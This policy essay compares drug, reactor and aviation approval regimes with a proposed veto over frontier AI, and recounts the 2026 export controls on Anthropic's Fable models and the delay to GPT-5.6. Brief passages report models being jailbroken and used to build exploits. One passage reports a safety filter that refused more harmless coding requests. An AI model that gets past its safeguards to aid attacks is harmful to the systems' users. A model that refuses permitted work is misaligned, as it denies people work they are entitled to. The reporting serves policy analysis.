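In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of requiring proof that drugs work. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, after Congress began requiring this proof. Peltzman used how the number of new drugs had earlier varied with the size of the market to predict how many there would have been without the law, then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth. According to Reason magazine's 1976 *Spotlight* profile, he found that the law had halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year. He also found that it hadn't reduced the share of ineffective drugs.

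The study had a mixed reception. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in an economics journal in 1975, and a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes policy experts' response to this kind of work as "exceedingly chilly". There are good reasons to doubt the study's findings. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and drug discovery slowed in Britain too, though less sharply. The finding about ineffective drugs is the weakest, because it relies on what doctors kept prescribing. The FDA's review of older products found many ineffective, so doctors had evidently been prescribing useless drugs for years.

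The FDA could already block drugs before 1962, so Peltzman's study is better evidence about the cost of making an existing veto stricter than about the cost of introducing one.

The 1992 law that introduced user fees also led the FDA to review drugs faster. In more recent work, the economists Philipson and Sun estimate that faster review was worth $18–31 billion to patients and companies, and that the cost in reduced safety was at most $5.6–16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit therefore exceeds the highest estimate of the cost. However, the safety estimate is based on drugs that companies later withdrew, and some harmful drugs stay on the market.

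Deadlines may still have caused some bad decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study by Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker of approval times for new drugs the FDA reviewed from 1950 to 2004. After the law that set review deadlines took effect, approvals bunched up just before those deadlines. The trade magazine MM+M reports that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that approving drugs "right up against the deadline" might have unintended consequences for safety.

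These percentages represent only about 14 and 6 drugs. The drugs with the most worrying evidence may also have taken the longest to review, in which case they might have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. The FDA disputed the result, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. Carpenter and colleagues corrected some of their data but kept their conclusion. This study and Philipson and Sun's could both be right, since a deadline can save many patients by speeding up good drugs and still let through a few bad ones.

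Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, examined whether the FDA's usual 2.5% threshold for a trial is too strict by looking for the threshold that would minimise the expected harm from wrongful approvals and refusals. They scored harm per patient from 0 (none) to 1 (death), giving 0.07 to the side effects of a useless drug, 0.71 to untreated or poorly treated pancreatic cancer, and 0.05 to prostate cancer in the same circumstances. On these scores, wrongly refusing a drug for pancreatic cancer does a patient about ten times as much harm as wrongly approving one, while for prostate cancer a wrongful approval is slightly worse.

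In the 2015 paper, the best significance threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% was too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases studied and too lenient for the other 5. The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

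These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs entering the trials work. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best threshold would be 51.2%, and more than half of the ineffective drugs would pass the trial. The exact numbers therefore shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the argument for being less strict when patients have no good alternative doesn't depend on them.

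Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, points out that many patients turn to unapproved treatments while they wait for a decision. These may be unsafe or useless, which adds to the harm caused by delay. Mulligan also finds that the rapid approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the whole economy as well as people's health.

### Why reactors became so expensive

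The NRC rarely refuses a reactor outright, so its critics mostly blame it for delay and expense. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), found that the real cost of building nuclear capacity rose 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to stricter safety standards, but he didn't regard the standards as a mistake. As the number of reactors grew, each one had to become safer just to stop the total risk from rising.

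Later studies attribute less of the cost increase to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of American plants item by item. More than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulatory and other costs overlap, because a new rule that makes builders redo finished work also raises the cost of supervision.

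Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that construction costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea. Critics objected that the study left out interest and that outsiders couldn't check the Korean figures. But South Korea licenses its reactors too, so if the figures are roughly right, licensing alone doesn't make reactors unaffordable. Building the same design repeatedly with the same firms seems to lower costs a great deal.

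How much the cost of a licence application matters also depends on what the company builds afterwards. NuScale said its first design application cost more than $500 million and took over 2 million hours of work. Much of that went on engineering and tests, some of which a careful company would have done anyway. The first project that planned to use NuScale's reactors had an estimated cost of $9.3 billion when its backers cancelled it in 2023, so the application cost about 5% as much. That would hardly have mattered if spread over 20 plants, but NuScale had none. At Vogtle, the total cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion, mostly after the NRC had granted the licences.

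People can also die when a reactor isn't built, if a coal plant runs instead and pollutes the air. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. We can't use that estimate to work out how many deaths the NRC caused by slowing construction, because utilities also cancelled reactors when electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose. No one has measured how many accidents the NRC prevented, either.

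### What aviation's safety record can tell us

Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Air travel grew greatly over the same period, which makes it hard to argue that a strict veto must ruin an industry.

Certification's share of the improvement is much harder to estimate. Jet engines, pilot training, weather radar and collision warnings improved too, and investigators learned from each crash. Every major aviation country certifies airliners, so there are no uncertified ones to compare them with. The closest available comparison is among small private aircraft. Home-built aircraft, which need no type certificate, made up nearly 10% of that fleet in the United States in 2011 but had 21% of the fatal accidents, according to the NTSB. However, their owners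 may fly differently, and amateur builders can make mistakes unrelated to the design.

Certification can also keep out equipment that would save lives. For years the expense of FAA approval discouraged owners of small aircraft from fitting angle-of-attack indicators, which help pilots avoid a stall. The FAA simplified its approval of these devices in 2014 for that reason. Certification can give false reassurance too, as it did with the 737 MAX.

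### How much time a veto could buy for AI

The drug studies compared hundreds of similar products with known results, but frontier AI has no such record. The method behind the trial thresholds might still be useful, because it makes people state how bad each mistake would be. But a more serious disease mainly increases the harm from wrongly refusing a drug, whereas a more capable model can increase the harm from both wrongful refusal and wrongful approval. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

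A national veto also can't stop foreign developers, as Castro pointed out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best public closed model first reached the score that the best downloadable model has now. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open-weight models are further behind the frontier in hacking, where the gap may matter more. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, based on China's GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

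If those gaps persist, an American refusal would delay the public's access to an ability by roughly three to seven months. In the earlier example, suppose each dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm, and an equivalent foreign model always appears after a few months. If defenders use the delay to prevent a quarter of the damage from the eight models that the ordinary review catches, the total cost is $98 billion ($80 billion of harm and $18 billion of lost benefits). That is just under the $100 billion cost of having no veto. If they prevent half, the total falls to $78 billion. The refusals might also cost less than $18 billion, because customers could switch to the foreign models. How defenders use the delay therefore matters about as much as whether the agency decides correctly.

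Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 is the best example so far of a delay put to use, although the delay was voluntary. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that was also good at building complete attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese model's developer, but Epoch AI's results also suggest that the danger is real.

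Finding a software flaw protects users only if the repair reaches them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed repairs that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used them to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

A veto might gain more time than the current gaps suggest. Foreign developers can train on the answers of leading American models, so keeping a model private might slow them down too. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. But if the United States held back its developers for longer than the gap, Chinese models could become the most capable. A long pause would therefore need an international agreement much more than a short delay would.

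The effect of a delay also depends on which work it stops. At the end of November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off training its next large model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of six weeks, largely because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model underestimates the effect slightly.

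The group expects a longer delay from making companies wait before they use each new model to improve its successors than from refusing a single training run. A 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures come from a model of the future, with wide uncertainty, and the group itself favours a pause. But the difference between the two approaches is a reason to doubt that refusing a single training run would gain much time, unless the agency could also restrict internal use.

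### How to find out which refusals were wrong

No plausible amount of experience will settle how likely the worst harm is. If developers released 20 frontier models without a catastrophe, we could conclude only that the risk per model was below about 15% (three divided by 20), using the same approximation as for the heater. For a long time, people will have to judge catastrophic risks from tests and smaller accidents.

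Researchers could learn much more about the cost of refusing AI models than about the cost of refusing drugs. The FDA almost never finds out what would have happened if it had approved a drug it refused, but an AI agency might find out within months, when someone else releases a comparable model. For each model it blocked, the agency could record in advance what harm it expected, from whom and how soon. If attackers then used the comparable model as predicted, the refusal would look justified. If ten such releases led to no harm, the agency would probably be too strict, although it would have to check whether defenders had used the delay to prevent the harm.

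Developers could also stagger access to new models, choosing at random which of 200 willing hospitals and power companies got a model three months early. Researchers could then compare how many flaws each group repaired and how much useful work the later group missed. That would give real values for two of the invented numbers in the example, which are how much useful work users lose during a delay and how much damage the delay lets defenders prevent.

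## Who restrains the agency that holds the veto

Even an honest agency will sometimes refuse a safe model because the evidence is misleading. An agency could also refuse one because the president dislikes the developer, or approve a dangerous one because its officials have come to share the developer's views. The best evidence of how a government might use a veto over AI comes from the summer of 2026, when the US government stopped one company's models and delayed another's without an AI licensing law.

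### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The head of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

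Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement. This is weaker than a ban on such requirements, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), reporting a White House official's defence of the policy, overstated this by describing the order as barring such a requirement. The order also gives companies no right to enforce it in court.

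The government used one of those other laws ten days later. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Fable 5 for the public, with strong filters against hacking requests, and Mythos 5, with fewer filters, for selected defenders of computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence for use of either model by anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement applied even inside the United States and covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

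Officials gave several reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might deploy the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's filters that could help make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model (summarised in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

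Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tried the technique on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

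Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar skills. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of revenge, but they had published no standard, so outsiders couldn't check whether another company's model would have passed.

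### How the models came back

On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing and research. Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the letter.

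OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to hold back a model of its own. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman had told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", and that about 20 partners would get the model at first. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said, in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

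On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A White House official disputed that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI said the model would be available the next day.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for, but didn't publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It warns, as a hypothetical, that under a secret process officials could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other. It also accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos.

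Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum, including Londoño at the libertarian Cato Institute, reached similar conclusions. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains why companies might feel they have to join. The test is classified, so a developer has to ask the government to find out whether its model is covered. Early access for trusted partners is also commercially valuable, and a company that doesn't join loses its say in who gets it.

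OpenAI may still have agreed to the delay because it thought the request reasonable. Stronger evidence of pressure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that he told a House hearing companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the June order's pathway. That threat makes the framework work much like a licence.

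### Why the courts couldn't help in time

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never this broadly.

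Whether the law allowed it depends partly on whether using a model over the internet is an export. A foreign user of Fable sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers, but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that in 2016 it decided "potential access" to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers or, as Rozenshtein suggests, that an answer which helps someone build a cyber weapon may itself be controlled information. The House evidently thought the law had a gap, because in January it passed a bill to cover remote access.

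A company challenging an ordinary federal decision can argue in court that the agency acted arbitrarily. But the U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the 2018 export law from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act on rulemaking, hearings and court review. A challenger mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that the department's evidence was weak.

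The government also had the advantage of speed. On June 23, as The Next Web (2026) reported, a customer called Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later. When an agency withdraws a restriction, it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal for this reason after the State Department ended its policy of refusing the exporter's licences. The argument failed in 2024, when the Supreme Court let a man continue a lawsuit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. But a ruling years later wouldn't have restored anyone's access to Fable in June.

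### Hearings, expiry dates and money

Congress questioned the government about a month after the letter. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter because the law didn't require it. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny it, and said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. The hearing produced some useful facts, but the models were already available again by then.

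Expiry dates can make Congress examine an agency's work more regularly. The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviews expires every five years, which gives Congress repeated chances to renegotiate the agency's targets. The current version runs out at the end of September 2027. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee a fresh decision, and Congress has simply kept extending the ban on passenger safety rules for spaceflight.

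If an agency can only issue stop orders, cutting its budget will probably mean it stops fewer products, but if companies need its approval first, a cut will make them wait longer. Since late 2015, for example, Congress has barred the FDA from spending money on proposed trials that use embryos with heritable genetic changes. The law treats such an application as if the FDA had never received it, so the usual 30-day clock never starts and the trial can't begin.

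Industry fees can protect an agency from budget cuts, but an agency that depends on the companies it judges may hesitate to offend them.

### What remains of the independent agency

For most of the last century, Congress tried to protect some regulators from politics by giving them fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for good cause. The NRC's five commissioners have this protection on paper, under a law that allows removal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the agency, who said the president had given no cause.

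A year later, on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this kind of protection was unconstitutional for another agency, the Federal Trade Commission. The controls on Fable ended the next day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such protections. In *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), the law firm Sidley interprets the ruling as covering the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. That very probably includes the NRC, since it issues and revokes licences.

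Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, and through the president to the people. This argument has some merit, because if an independent board wrongly blocked a model for years, nobody could vote its members out. But the same chain of command lets a president who has quarrelled with a developer dismiss a regulator for treating that developer fairly.

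Roberts left room for exceptions, naming the Federal Reserve and the federal courts, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Supporters of an AI agency could try to model it on the Federal Reserve, but an agency that licenses private companies looks much more like the NRC.

ControlAI's proposal for an independent regulator therefore needs rethinking. Congress could still create a board of experts with staggered terms, but it probably couldn't stop a president from firing members who disagreed. Outside appeals may be less independent too. An airline that loses its certificate can appeal to the NTSB, but Trump removed that board's vice chair in May 2025, and its other members may now be no better protected.

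### When a health secretary overruled the FDA

Political control of a veto is much older than these cases. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let shops sell Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, to customers of any age without a prescription. Its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, had concluded that adolescents could understand the product and use it safely. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, ordered the agency to refuse, arguing that the studies hadn't covered the youngest girls who could become pregnant. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on such a decision before. President Obama, who faced an election the next year, supported the refusal but denied taking part in it.

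Hamburg published her disagreement the same day. In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The administration dropped its appeal, and the agency approved the product for all ages that June.

Korman could compare Hamburg's written findings with the secretary's, and the Administrative Procedure Act let him ask whether the refusal was arbitrary. A judge reviewing the letter to Anthropic would have had neither advantage. Even with both, Korman took 16 months to rule, longer than many AI models stay on the market.

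### What the Constitution requires

Castro compares AI models with publishing, which raises a free-speech problem that doesn't arise when governments license drugs and reactors. Mark and Scher, who favour controls on dangerous AI, expect courts to find that the First Amendment doesn't protect model weights, since people don't use them to communicate with each other. They think it probably does protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, as well as text that people produce with a model. The law is unsettled. A leading precedent from the 1990s concerned export licences for encryption software, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the case.

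If a court treated a model's release as speech, the form of the veto would matter a great deal, because the government can hardly ever ban a publication outright in advance. Mark and Scher use the test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, which requires the harm to be direct, immediate and irreparable. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

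Courts more readily accept licensing schemes that have clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and that require the government to justify a refusal. A full licence fits badly with the last condition because the developer must prove that its model is safe. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come closer to meeting these conditions, although a court might not consider six weeks quick. A narrow power therefore has a constitutional advantage if models count as speech. The advantage would be smaller if judges saw a test for help with making viruses as a rule about what a model does, not what it expresses. In 2010 the Supreme Court also let Congress ban training for terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack, so it might accept a serious but uncertain danger as a reason for limits.

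An AI agency also needs clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court relied on this requirement when it stopped the FDA from regulating tobacco, and applied it more broadly in 2022 in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a case about power plants. A president who used export rules to create a general AI licence would face the same objection. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But it based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, and export controls are largely exempt from that Act, so exporters may benefit less than other companies.

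Mark and Scher regard due process as a minor obstacle, provided the law specifies when a developer gains a right to develop or release its model. A company is entitled to notice and a hearing only if it stands to lose something it already has a legal right to. Anthropic, which was already selling Fable to the public, would have had a stronger claim to both than a developer waiting for its first approval.

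### When regulators serve the industry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, a result now called regulatory capture. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out competitors and lets four developers charge their 200 million users an extra $400 million a year in total. Each user loses $2 a year and probably never notices, while each developer gains $100 million and can afford to lobby for the rule every year.

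Regulators can also come to favour an industry without any lobbying, because they rely on its experts or hope to work for it. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that 15 of 26 reviewers of drugs for cancer and blood disorders who left the FDA went on to work for or advise drug companies. That doesn't show that the reviewers had been lenient, since drug companies are the natural employers for people with their skills.

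In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found better evidence among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state bank supervisors, who by rule take turns examining the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Who examined a bank clearly affected its rating, though state officials may have been lenient to protect local economies more than their own careers.

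In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter and David Moss warn against diagnosing capture too easily. They ask critics to show that a policy departs from the public interest and that the industry brought this about. By that test, the Civil Aeronautics Board's four decades without a new major airline are a good candidate for capture. The FAA's delegation of work to Boeing is less clear, because even a regulator with no sympathy for Boeing would have needed Boeing's engineers.

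An AI agency would be unusually exposed to outside influence. It would need the developers' models, computers and specialists to do its tests, and Anthropic promised the government all three in June. Reddy also mentions proposals for the government to take ownership stakes in AI companies, which would give the government a financial reason not to block their products. Companies could also try to use the agency against their competitors. Amazon, whose report helped bring about Fable's shutdown, sells its own AI models. It is also a major investor in Anthropic, which gave it reasons not to want a shutdown, but another competitor might have none.

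### Restraints that would have mattered in June 2026

Some of the safeguards in current bills would have made little difference to Anthropic, because the export controls it faced lasted only 18 days. The FRONTIER Act limits a provisional order to 45 days and gives the Secretary up to 30 days to decide after a request for a hearing.

The Act's list of grounds would have mattered more. Lutnick would have needed at least a preliminary judgement that Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to defend if weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report. He would also have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and send the order to Congress within three days. Cybersecurity experts could have argued about the evidence in June, if Congress had made it public.

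But the government might have avoided this by citing a different reason. The Act would stop officials from using other laws against a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, whereas Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply "regardless of the authority used", which would close that gap.

Anthropic's October draft bill would have required the department to persuade a judge before restricting Fable. On the public evidence, the department would probably have failed. But if Sacks was right about the danger, attackers could have kept using Fable while the court deliberated. Anthropic's framework also suggests requiring officials to treat equally capable models alike, which would have caused less delay. The department would then have had to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well, or explain why the same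 ability was more dangerous in Fable.

None of these rules would have covered the delay to GPT-5.6, because the government issued no order and OpenAI didn't object. Congress could require officials to publish, within a few days, any request to hold back a model, with their reasons and any conditions. OpenAI could still have agreed, but its customers and competitors would have known what the government had asked for and why.
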